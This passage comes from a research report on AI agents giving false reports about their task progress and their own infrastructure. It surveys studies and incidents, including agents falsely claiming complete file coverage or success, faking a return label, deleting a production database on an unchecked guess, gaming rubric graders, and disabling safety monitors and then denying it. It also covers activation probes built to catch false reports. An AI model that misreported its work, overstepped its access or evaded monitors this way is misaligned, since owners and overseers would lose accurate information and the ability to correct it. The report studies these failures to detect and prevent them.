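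The false claims also hid real omissions. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents missed 58% of them in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32% in runs where they touched every file. Agents missed even more, 77%, in runs where they admitted a gap, but they had told users that coverage was incomplete.

In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, additional agents that take on parts of the job. Requiring them increased the share of reviews that touched every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

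The models in this study are much newer than those Guo and colleagues tested, so the problem is not limited to older models. The exact rates are harder to generalise. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore a rate for jobs chosen partly because agents cut corners on them. However, the measure is lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and none of these runs count as misleading, whatever the agent claimed.

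### Reports during a task

An owner may also ask about a job's progress before it finishes, and software sometimes uses the agent's answer to decide whether to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had measured a connection speed of 27.5 Mbps when the task required at least 200. The agent signalled that it was done, and the software ended the run.

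To check agents' reports throughout a task, the researchers made agents on tau2-bench's telecom tasks end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act but nothing changed yet, something changed but not finished, or finished. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The state is the same for the first two tags, so they accepted either one before the agent's first change. The reports are about progress on a customer's problem, not the agent's own infrastructure.

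Of 11 models that ran on the full set of tasks, four usually left out the tag. The other seven gave the correct stage at these rates:

| Model (% correct) | Before the first change | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 6 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 12 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 | 16 | 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96 | 54 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 74 | 64 |
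| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 48 |

Five of the seven models were least accurate in the middle of the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were least accurate at the end. Claude Opus 5, tested on a slightly smaller set of tasks, showed a similar drop, from 95% during the work to 64% after completion. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrapped their replies in JSON, a data format, which the strict scoring rule rejected. Under that rule, GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at every stage. The table gives both models' results after the researchers removed the wrapper.

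The wrong tags mostly understated progress. For the five models that did worst between the first change and completion, 82% to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags in that period named a stage before the first change, and the rest claimed completion too early. After completion, every wrong tag from Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named an earlier stage.

This is the reverse of false success, and it could also cause trouble on a real machine. If an agent changes one of three firewall rules but reports that it changed nothing, the owner might cancel the job, believing the firewall is untouched, or tell another agent to start over.

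Some of the errors after completion are easier to defend. The benchmark counts a task as complete as soon as the environment meets its conditions, but the agent may not know this until the customer confirms that the phone works. Excluding tasks that end in a handover to a human, GPT-6 Astra had completed the task at 42 points where the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was solved, and it reported completion at none of them. If it had no other evidence, a report of completion would have been true but unsupported. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern does not establish why the models did not report completion.

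Agents can also score low on accuracy without making false statements. The researchers built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scheduling and customer-support conversations in which they could require a report at any stage. Again, most of the seven models they first tested did worse before completion than after it, but mainly because they omitted the report or called a tool instead. Reports that gave the wrong stage made up at most 13.6% of outcomes at any stage.

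In one scripted test, the researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed for the unfinished step and assigned that step to another system. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to being finished. Some agents may have meant that their own part was done, but a program waiting for the whole task to finish would have stopped too early.

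### False reports in ordinary use

All of these rates come from designed tasks. The nearest evidence from everyday work is in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and programming agents from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent did, then checked each one against the evidence in the conversation. This left 16,118 episodes. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported the status of its own work.

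That is about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, although one session can contain several. Some were about infrastructure, such as claims that an upload or deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not. Others were about the software under development, such as a claim that a button worked. Tang and colleagues put both in the same category, so they don't give a separate rate for infrastructure.

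The study includes only false reports that a developer noticed and disputed in the chat, so it misses cases where the developer believed the agent or fixed the problem without mentioning it. The sample is also limited to people who chose to make their logs public. Errors by GPT-5.4 matter less, since human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes over time, but the number of episodes per developer message fell, so the growing share alone doesn't show that agents misreported their work more often. Misreporting made up 26.7% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.4% in code editors. Developers tend to delegate larger jobs on the command line, where agents also more often affected things outside the code, such as deployments.

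Companies that run agents have more data than this. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI, for instance, lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic, but that too concerns programming. No published study appears to measure how often agents in ordinary deployment make false reports about their own infrastructure. Such a study would need a sample of everyday reports about machines, accounts, scheduled jobs and backups, including reports nobody disputed, and an independent check of each one before the state of the system changed.

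False fault reports are even less well covered. Tang and colleagues might have recorded a claim like the one Replit's agent made as a wrong diagnosis, but only if the developer had discovered that it was false and told the agent. Wrong diagnoses made up 11.6% of their episodes.

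## Why do agents report states that do not hold?

Errors can occur at any point between a tool call and the agent's report. The tool may return a misleading result, or act on a different object from the one the agent later names. The model may misread the result, rely on it after it is out of date, or lose it when the harness shortens the context. It may also write that a task succeeded because accounts of tasks usually end in success, and its training may have rewarded it for doing so. The evidence is strongest for misleading tool results, which researchers have tested in controlled experiments, and weakest for training.

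### Misleading answers from tools

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure as a response that has a success status but doesn't answer the request. For example, a service may accept a change but not apply it.

Some misleading answers follow from ordinary conventions. When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 normally means success. Suppose an agent backs up a database with a command that exports the data and passes it to a compression program. By default, the shell returns only the last program's exit code. If the export fails and produces no data, the compression program can still succeed. The exit code is then 0, and the backup folder contains a small, valid compressed file with no data in it.

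An agent can also mistake an accepted request for a completed one. A cloud provider might accept a request to restore a database within a second, although the restore itself takes an hour and fails halfway through. An agent that reported the database as restored would be wrong, because it had only requested the restore. The Antigravity agent blamed its missing files on this kind of confusion.

Empty results are harder to interpret because they are sometimes correct. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four requests to a commercial data service, changing only two filters. A search for the seniority level "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned none. Writing the range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884, the same number as leaving out the range, so the service had apparently ignored that filter.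 All four responses had the standard HTTP status code for success, and none contained an error.

Both mistakes could produce false reports about infrastructure. If an agent searched for backups with a misspelt filter and got an empty list, it might report that no backups exist, which would be a false fault report. If the service ignored a date filter instead, the agent might mistake last month's backup for last night's and report a false success.

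Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested how much a tool's response affects what an agent reports. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line, and set one tool to fail in each run. The faults were in the agents' own tools and storage, but the agents' answers were about the data, such as a revenue total. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs, the agent presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the operating system denied permission.

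In one such answer, the agent gave total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the half of the rows it received, so its error was claiming that the total covered all of them, though the researchers call this fabrication.

In a further experiment, they kept the tasks, the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

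| What the tool returned (% of runs) | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

This is good evidence that misleading output causes false answers, because nothing else differed. The size of the effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 gave wrong or unsupported answers 25% of the time with partial data and 0% with a clear refusal, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave them 37% of the time with partial data and 33% with a clear refusal.

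Telling agents to be honest did little about this particular problem. An added instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values reduced the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Agents can't disclose a gap they haven't noticed. When tools returned partial or corrupted data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating the call would have returned degraded data again, so asking for a row count would have been a better check.

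The fault may lie outside the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, attributes silent failures to the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool. A wrapper is the code that connects an agent to a service. If a backup service returned a clear warning but the wrapper passed on only the file name, the agent would not see the warning.

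### Acting on the wrong object

A tool's answer can be accurate and still lead to a false report if the answer and the report are about different things. Ash's reset worked on its local mail program, but Ash reported that the email on Proton's servers was gone. The agent that reported a new version of some software "deployed and healthy" had checked the old version.

An agent can also act on a mistaken belief about an object without reporting anything false. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database this way in April 2026. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the company was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It assumed the deletion would affect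 only staging, the part of the system reserved for testing. One API call wiped the production database and the newer backups, which were on the same volume, but a three-month-old backup survived.

In this account, the agent's error led to a deletion rather than a false statement to Jer Crane, the company's founder. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If it had told Crane beforehand that production was safe, the same unchecked belief would have led to a false report.

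There is good evidence for the deletion but weaker evidence for the agent's belief. The agent described its guess only after Crane asked what went wrong, and a model can write a plausible explanation for an action without access to the reason for it. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the API call would be better evidence.

It isn't clear how often agents confuse one object with another. In the closest measurement, by Guo and colleagues, agents often answered from a similarly named file when they couldn't open the right one. Some of those agents may have known they were using a substitute, so the result doesn't measure confusion alone.

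### Misread and outdated observations

Sometimes the tool returns the right information about the right object, and the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. A developer found an example while testing whether browser agents could log in to a practice website with a username and password. The page's "Login" link changes to "Logout" after a successful login.

An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B logged in successfully. It correctly noted that the "Logout" link showed a successful login, but then clicked that link, which logged it out and brought back the "Login" link. Its final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

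The agent read both pages accurately, and its first conclusion was correct, but it then took another step that undid the login. It treated the new page as confirmation too, although the same link had been there before it started. Only the first half of its report was true, even though no tool had returned an error and the page it was reading was current.

This happened in 34 of 89 runs, with rates from 10% to 60% in different sessions. After the developer added three links above "Logout", which had been the first link on the page, the failure did not occur in any of 26 runs. The agent's extra click apparently depended on the link's position, but the change did not help the agent recognise when it had finished.

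An agent running on Mistral Small saw the same "Logout" link, stopped and correctly reported success. In another test, the developer ended the session halfway through, and in 18 of 20 runs Mistral Small noticed and reported that the login page had returned. So at least one model could usually interpret the page correctly. The evidence comes from one person's software and one small task, and the company that hosted the Llama model has since withdrawn it. But the case concerns the state of the agent's own session, which few of the larger studies measure.

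An outdated observation is a different problem. If the agent had based its report on the earlier page, it would have said that the "Logout" link was present, which was true before its last click. Agents can make their own observations outdated by changing what they have just measured.

### Losing the error when the context gets shorter

When the harness condenses a long history, a step called compaction, it can remove the evidence of a failure while leaving the plan intact.

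Suppose an agent is moving backups to a new disk. It plans to copy the files, compare them with the originals and then point the nightly job at the new disk. The copy stops early with the error "No space left on device", one line among thousands. The harness then condenses the history to "Moving backups to the new disk. Copied the files. Next: update the nightly job." The model updates the job and reports that the move is complete. Its report matches everything left in its context, but the original history contained the error.

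The goal and the next steps obviously belong in a summary, but the importance of one error line may only become clear later. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that nobody can know during compaction what the agent will need. In one of its examples, from a research task, the summary replaced a name the agent had confirmed, "Tom Thumb", with an invented one. The agent followed the invented name and never recovered.

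*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced failed runs back to the action that caused each failure, excluding nine runs from a scenario with an inconsistent reference solution. In 29 of the remaining 35, the harmful action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in earlier output from the environment, three were contradicted by it, and four were supported. The summary presented everything as fact, so the agent could not distinguish what the environment had established from what the summariser had inferred.

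The runs came from only ten scenarios, and counting each type of failure once per scenario gives 15 of 19 cases. The count covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often an unsupported entry did no harm. It also measures wrong actions, not false reports. A model that acts on a false entry could easily repeat it to the user, but this is an inference.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) also examined failures after compaction, and its six kinds of error include critical omissions and lost progress. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The report's summary instructions separate actions the agent issued from effects it observed, a distinction that matters especially for status reports. Issuing a command to export a file is weaker evidence of success than seeing the saved file. If a summary records both as "exported the file", a reader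 can't tell whether the agent saw the result.

### Writing the likely ending

A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it. People who write about a task often describe the steps and then say that the steps worked. A model might therefore report success even when it has received no output that it could misread.

The clearest test asks models to do things they have no tools for, such as running a shell command or querying a database. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided making something up in 35.1% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 26.0%, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out an invented tool call and result. When Mythos Preview avoided making something up, it usually said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

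No tool ran, so none could have misled the models here. The prompts were requests for exactly the kind of output that the models invented, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The large improvement in Mythos Preview also shows that predicting text doesn't make this tendency inevitable.

Reasoning before answering does not always prevent false reports, because a model can use its reasoning to justify the likely ending, a report of success. Advani read the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which claimed success in 79% of its failed customer-service tasks. The model argued that the requested action should have worked and told the customer that it had, without checking whether the database had changed. The reasoning in these runs averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models, and its most distinctive phrases included "successfully" and "inform the customer".

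This finding concerns one model and customers' records, and it is observational, so it can't show that the reasoning caused the false claims. Kaynar and colleagues ran an experiment with different models and found the opposite effect. When they stopped agents from reasoning before each action, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with an increase for every model. Written reasoning seems to help when the model uses it to question a result, but not when the model starts by assuming that the action worked.

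Advani's data from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, are also consistent with agents assuming success. The strongest predictors of a false success were patterns in which the agent kept reading data, such as a list of payments, and then declared the task complete without changing anything. Honest failures more often involved repeated attempts to make a change, such as placing the same order two or three times. Similarly, Kaynar and colleagues found that, when faults were lasting, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave wrong or unsupported answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. Repeated errors may make agents less likely to assume success, although agents that retry may also be more careful in general.

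### Training that rewards the report

The tendency to claim success could come partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The argument has four steps:

1. For some tasks, the grader sees only text and cannot inspect the system.
2. The grader gives a claim of success a higher score than an admission of failure.
3. After a failed task, a false claim of success therefore earns more on average than an honest report, unless the grader catches enough of the false claims.
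4. Training makes false claims more common, and the habit carries over to real use.

In the third step, training favours a false claim of success when (1 − d) × a > b, where a is the score for a claim of success that the grader accepts, b is the score for admitting failure, and d is the probability that the grader catches a false claim and gives it zero. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, for example, the grader must catch more than 78% of false claims to remove the incentive.

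There is some evidence for the first two steps. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of training for agents that operate screen interfaces, describes language models that grade fixed logs of an agent's run, as well as newer methods that query the live environment. A log usually contains more than the final report, so these graders have some other information about the system, but the report can still sway a grader. In Advani's study, three models judged customer-service runs for completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with admissions of failure, whatever the actual outcome. Advani tested these judges as monitors and did not use them for training.

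Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that such a grader can change a model's behaviour, in *OPD Before RL*. They trained small language models to answer science questions, with a larger model scoring each answer against a list of criteria. One model learned to claim that it had met the criteria instead of meeting them. When asked to derive a physics formula, it described the sections a derivation would contain, said the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to a model with different earlier training whose answer contained actual formulas.

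A search for such claims flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers had the same grader regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone, and the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The grader could have detected the missing derivation from the answer itself. A grader that sees only the statement "the backup exists" has even less evidence for judging whether it does.

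Text-only grading was not enough to produce this behaviour, though. The model with different earlier training went through the same reinforcement learning with the same grader, but the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers. The first model had previously been trained on answers from a larger model that was told to maximise the score. Some of those answers may already have contained such claims, and reinforcement learning may then have amplified what the first model had learned from them. These models also had no tools and reported on their own answers, not on a machine.

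Other evidence is less direct. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt detected that the judge favoured certain keywords and made every explanation begin with them. This raised the score without improving the explanations, but the program changed only the prompt, not the model's training. Halstead and Westover apply the argument to models that must follow a set procedure in reasoning that the grader can't see. A model that falsely claims to have followed the procedure is still rewarded if the procedure would have given the same answer. In a small test, o3-mini lied about its reasoning more often when a hint made a false claim more likely to be rewarded. They predict that more training of this kind would increase such lies, but a test on a finished model can't confirm that.

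The claim that this kind of training causes agents to misreport their infrastructure is therefore still an inference. A direct test would be to train the same agent twice, once with a grader that reads only its reports and once with a grader that also checks the machine, and then compare the reports. The second grader needs to do both, because a grader that checked only the machine would give a failed task the same score whether or not the agent admitted the failure.

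### Finding the cause of a particular false report

Suppose an agent reports that last night's backup is on the standby server, and it isn't there. To find out why, an investigator needs the record of tool calls with their original outputs, the text that was in the model's context when it wrote the report, and the state of the server as close to that time as possible. Four checks then narrow down the cause:

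1. Find a tool call that could have established the claim. If there is none, and no summary contained the claim either, the model probably wrote the likely ending.
2. Compare the output of that call with the actual state of whatever it checked. If the output showed a complete copy and the copy was incomplete, the tool's answer was misleading.
3. Compare names and identifiers. If the output was true of another server, volume or account, the agent reported on the wrong object.
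4. Check whether the output was still in the context. If a summary had replaced it and left out an error, compaction is the likely cause. If the output was still there, the model misread it or the state changed afterwards, and the times of the output and the change will usually show which.

More than one of these causes can apply to the same report. For example, a tool might return an ambiguous message that a summary then turns into a definite success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that compaction does not necessarily cause the failures that follow it, and recommends paired repeats. In the backup case, the investigator could restart the agent from just before its report, several times with the summary and several times with the full history. If the false report mostly appears with the summary, compaction probably caused it. The investigator could test a misleading tool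 answer the same way, by replacing it with a clear error message.

None of these checks can show whether training was responsible, because a false claim looks the same in the record whether or not a grader rewarded it during training. Testing for an effect of training requires comparing a model before and after a stage of training, and even then the cause may be unclear. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations changed with the stage of training, but its design could not identify which reward, if any, caused the change.

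## Does the agent know that its report is false?

A person who knows that a backup failed and says that it ran is lying. It is less clear what "know" means for an agent, and no single experiment settles it. But researchers can test three narrower questions about a false report:

1. Did the model's context contain evidence against the report when the model wrote it?
2. Do the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain a signal of the failure?
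3. Does the report change when researchers change only what the agent stands to gain, or who will read it?

If the agent's context contained the evidence, missing information can't explain the report. If the report also changes with the incentive, it is less likely to be a simple mistake. Most of the experiments are about documents, simulated apps or advice, not the agent's own infrastructure.

### Evidence in the context

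The record of a run usually shows what text the model had received. For example, Smyth and colleagues counted false claims of complete review, which contradicted the agents' own contexts.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case from AppWorld's simulated apps. A user asked agents to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another created a text file, gave it the label's original file name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable return label. That agent's context contained both the failed attempt and its own command to create the substitute. The run with the false report also scored higher on task completion.

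The benchmark's "deception" label doesn't always require this kind of evidence. An LLM judge labels a report "falsification" if it contains an explicit claim that the record of the run contradicts. Only the labels for leaving out or playing down a problem require that the model had already observed it. Of the 414 deceptive runs that received a specific label, 343 were falsifications. Zhang and colleagues say their labels describe observable reporting, not intent.

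A model may fail to use evidence in its context, such as an error message thousands of lines above the report. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested whether a reminder would help. Their agents, which used simulated tools, sometimes took an unauthorised action and then described it falsely. In one group of runs with unauthorised actions, 80% of the reports were false. When the researchers inserted the true activity log just before the report, 71% were still false. Overlooking a distant line therefore explains few of these false reports, although a model can still misread a log placed just before its report.

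### How MCAIR predicts a false report

MCAIR (Xu et al., October 2026) looks for signs in the model's activations that a false report is coming. It defines "completion unfaithfulness" as φ_exec < φ_report, the same form as upward deception. Here φ_exec is 1 if the run completed the task, and φ_report is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that it did. Otherwise, each is 0.

To build their dataset, the researchers took the impossible tasks from Guo and colleagues' benchmark of broken and missing tools and added similar tasks, written by GPT-5.5, that agents could complete. Three fairly small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, attempted the tasks under three versions of the standing instructions. One version told the agent not to give up, one left that line out, and one told it to report anything it couldn't verify.

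The design of the tasks fixed φ_exec in advance, so the human annotators only had to judge the final reports on the impossible tasks. The dataset contains 3,210 runs:

- 940 false reports of completion
- 839 honest reports of failure
- 1,431 successful runs

The researchers repeated some runs to balance the false and honest reports, so these counts don't measure how often the models misreport. The reports are about documents, but in some tasks a broken tool, which is part of the agent's infrastructure, caused the failure.

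At each step, MCAIR records the activations in one layer of the model at the last token of the input, before the model writes its response. It then joins the activations from the first step, a weighted average of those from the two or three steps before the report, and those from just before the model writes the report. A probe (logistic regression, a simple classifier) converts the result into a risk score between 0 and 1. The probe learns from labelled runs which patterns came before false reports.

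Xu and colleagues measured the probe on tasks that they had kept out of its training:

| Model | AUC, probe | AUC, best LLM judge | Share of false reports the probe caught | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 88% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 83% | 78% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 84% | 75% |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with a false report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen run without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The probe had some advantage in the comparison with LLM judges because it was trained on hundreds of labelled runs of the same kinds of task.

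These scores may also overstate how well the probe detects false reports. Every false report came from an impossible task, while 63% of the runs without a false report came from tasks the agent had completed. A probe that recognised failed tasks perfectly, but could not tell honest reports of failure from false reports of success, would still have an AUC of about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.82. The actual scores are higher, so the probe does separate honest from false reports to some extent. If the test runs had the same mix as the whole dataset, its AUC on failed tasks alone would be at least 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model.

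Some of that could come from recognising the type of task. In the dataset, 72% of runs with a broken download tool had a false report, compared with 34% of runs where the right file was useless and a similarly named file was nearby. A classifier given only the run's task type (one of five types of impossible task) would have an AUC of about 0.66.

The probe also depends heavily on activations from the first step, before any tool has returned a result. Without them, its F1 score, which combines the last two columns of the table, fell from 0.80 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B. That model's risk score was already high early in runs that ended in false reports. At the first step, the score can't reflect an error message because the model hasn't received one yet.

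Xu and colleagues removed all web-research tasks from the training data and then tested the probe on those tasks. For Qwen3-8B, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. A few dozen labelled examples raised it to 0.84. For PDF tasks, the AUC was 0.90 without any labelled examples. To use such a probe on backup reports, an owner would therefore need labelled examples of them and a separate probe for each model.

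### What MCAIR's correction step achieves

If the risk score exceeds 0.5 during a run, MCAIR replaces the agent's next prompt with an instruction to review its history. The agent must check whether it obtained the required evidence, identify failed tools and disclose any substitute source. The harness can trigger this review up to three times, with at most two rounds each time. If the score is still too high when the agent writes its report, MCAIR prompts it up to twice to revise the report.

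The researchers tested the correction on impossible tasks only:

| Model and instructions | False reports without correction | False reports with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to be honest | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, told not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
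| Gemma3-12B, told to be honest | 37.7% | 14.0% |

On average, false reports fell from 56.9% to 16.3% of runs. Xu and colleagues give the reduction as 40.6%, which is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is about 71%.

This is a large effect, but the experiment didn't test what would worry an owner most, which is whether wrong alarms lead agents to report faults that don't exist. All of these tasks had failed, so admitting failure was always correct. In the detection test, about a quarter of the probe's alarms were wrong, and some agents might respond to a wrong alarm by withdrawing a true report of success. The experiment also compared the review with different standing instructions, rather than with the same review sent to every agent, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the probe.

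The correction sometimes failed even when the probe worked. One agent couldn't obtain a document about the Human Genome Project, so it wrote a research note from a related PDF instead. The risk score stayed high through repeated reviews, but in its final report the agent still presented the note as finished and didn't mention the substitution.

### Why an internal signal does not show intent

A probe finds a statistical pattern that comes before false reports. The pattern might reflect the infrastructure failure, a difficult type of request, or a general tendency to finish with a confident answer. Even if it does reflect the failure, the model may not use that information when it writes the report. Intent also requires that the model make the claim because it is false or because it would mislead the reader.

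Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar signal from a model that had not written the reports. They fed transcripts of Gemini agents to GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUC of 0.98, but it caught only 19% of the deceptive runs when the researchers set it to raise false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. GLM had no intentions regarding Gemini's users, and its activations contained the signal because the contradiction was in the text it processed.

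Text also contains much of the information that a probe can find inside the model that wrote the report. Fayyazi and colleagues used a probe to predict false reports just before the agents wrote them, with an AUC of 0.745. But when the agents were under no pressure to hide their reasoning, a classifier that used only the text outperformed the probe, at 0.76 against 0.67.

Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them, because it can show that a pattern affects the report. Fayyazi and colleagues took several continuations from the same point in a run and calculated the average difference in activations between honest and false ones. Adding this difference while the model reasoned about its report reduced false reports from 71% to 44%, while a random change of the same kind had almost no effect. When they used the method in a different set of runs, however, the false-report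 rate went from 48% to 60%. The pattern therefore influences some reports, but changing it does not reliably make the agent honest.

### Changing the incentive but not the evidence

The closest available test for infrastructure is in the table of corrections above. The tools were equally broken under all three sets of instructions, but Qwen3-8B made false reports in 73.6% of runs with neutral instructions and 33.1% when told to be honest. Encouraging it not to give up made little difference. Many agents evidently had enough information to admit the failure but didn't do so by default. This doesn't establish a motive, because the honesty instruction also explained which problems to disclose.

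In other experiments, the prompt states a reward directly. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) tested four small models that process images. Each model read a position on a scale and advised a recipient, and the prompt described a simulated payment. Evidence that the payment distorted the advice came mainly from one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Two of the models misread the images so often that the test could not separate distortion from error.

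*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) varied only the audit rule, giving models the same menu of truthful and untruthful reports each time. When the menu listed each option's expected reward, models almost always chose what the rule rewarded, whether that was leaving information out or telling the truth. When they had to work out the best choice from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. This shows that models can follow a stated incentive to misreport, but gives little reason to think that they usually look for one.

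Pressure can also push reports in a direction that doesn't suit the person applying it. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made judgments for a financial audit. Pressure from the client, who would benefit from leniency, did not make the GPT-6 models, Opus or Sonnet more lenient in any trial. An unsupported challenge from a senior partner did change their judgments, but it moved the GPT-6 models and Opus only towards more cautious estimates. Deference to authority fits these results better than a plan to please the client.

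AgentDecept tests agents under pressure as they carry out whole tasks. The pressures in its 477 tasks include orders from an authority, threats to the agent's future use and corrupted tools, and each task has a twin without the pressure. Under pressure, the judge found deceptive reports in none of Claude Opus 5's 472 clearly judged runs, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's, 15.0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The main results don't compare these rates with rates on the twins, so they don't show how many of the deceptive reports the pressure caused. Corrupted tools also change the evidence an agent receives as well as its incentives.

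The instructions in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tell a model that either the user or only a private grader will see its answer, and that the user's reaction will never affect its score. Researchers could run a similar test on infrastructure reports by giving an agent the same failed backup log each time and changing only whether the owner would check the backup. If false reports became more common when nobody would check, a misreading of the log could not explain the difference. No published experiment appears to have done this with an agent's own machine.

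### Why a confession is weak evidence

After an incident, people often ask the agent what happened. Its answer is another report by the same model, so the problem that made the original report false can affect the answer too. This applies even when the answer sounds like a confession, as when the Antigravity agent said that it had invented test results and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database said that it had guessed. The wording of the question also often suggests an answer. A user who asks "Why did you lie about the backup?" tells the model that the report was false and that they believe the falsehood was deliberate.

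A confession is evidence of a lie only if a model that lied is more likely to confess than one that made a mistake. Suppose that, when asked, a model that lied would confess 90% of the time and a mistaken one 60%. If a lie and a mistake were equally likely beforehand, a confession would raise the probability of a lie from 50% to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

Models sometimes admit to traits they were not trained to have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about four such traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, and the model admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions could happen to be true, since a model can invent citations without special training.

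Denials are unreliable too. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a component and then denied doing so. The company had no satisfying explanation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct answers about how they would behave had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the models tended to understate harmful behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a similarly weak correlation, 0.09, between models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of their behaviour. Both results concern general tendencies, so they are only indirect evidence of how reliably an agent answers a specific question such as "Did you run the backup?"

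A confession can still help an investigation if it contains something to check. An investigator can easily check "I never ran the copy command" against the record of tool calls, unlike a claimed motive such as "I wanted to look competent." The investigator could also ask the same question of copies of the agent whose reports were true. If those copies also confess, the original confession is very weak evidence. Training a model to report its own misconduct might make its admissions more informative, but they would still need checking.

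### Mistake or deception?

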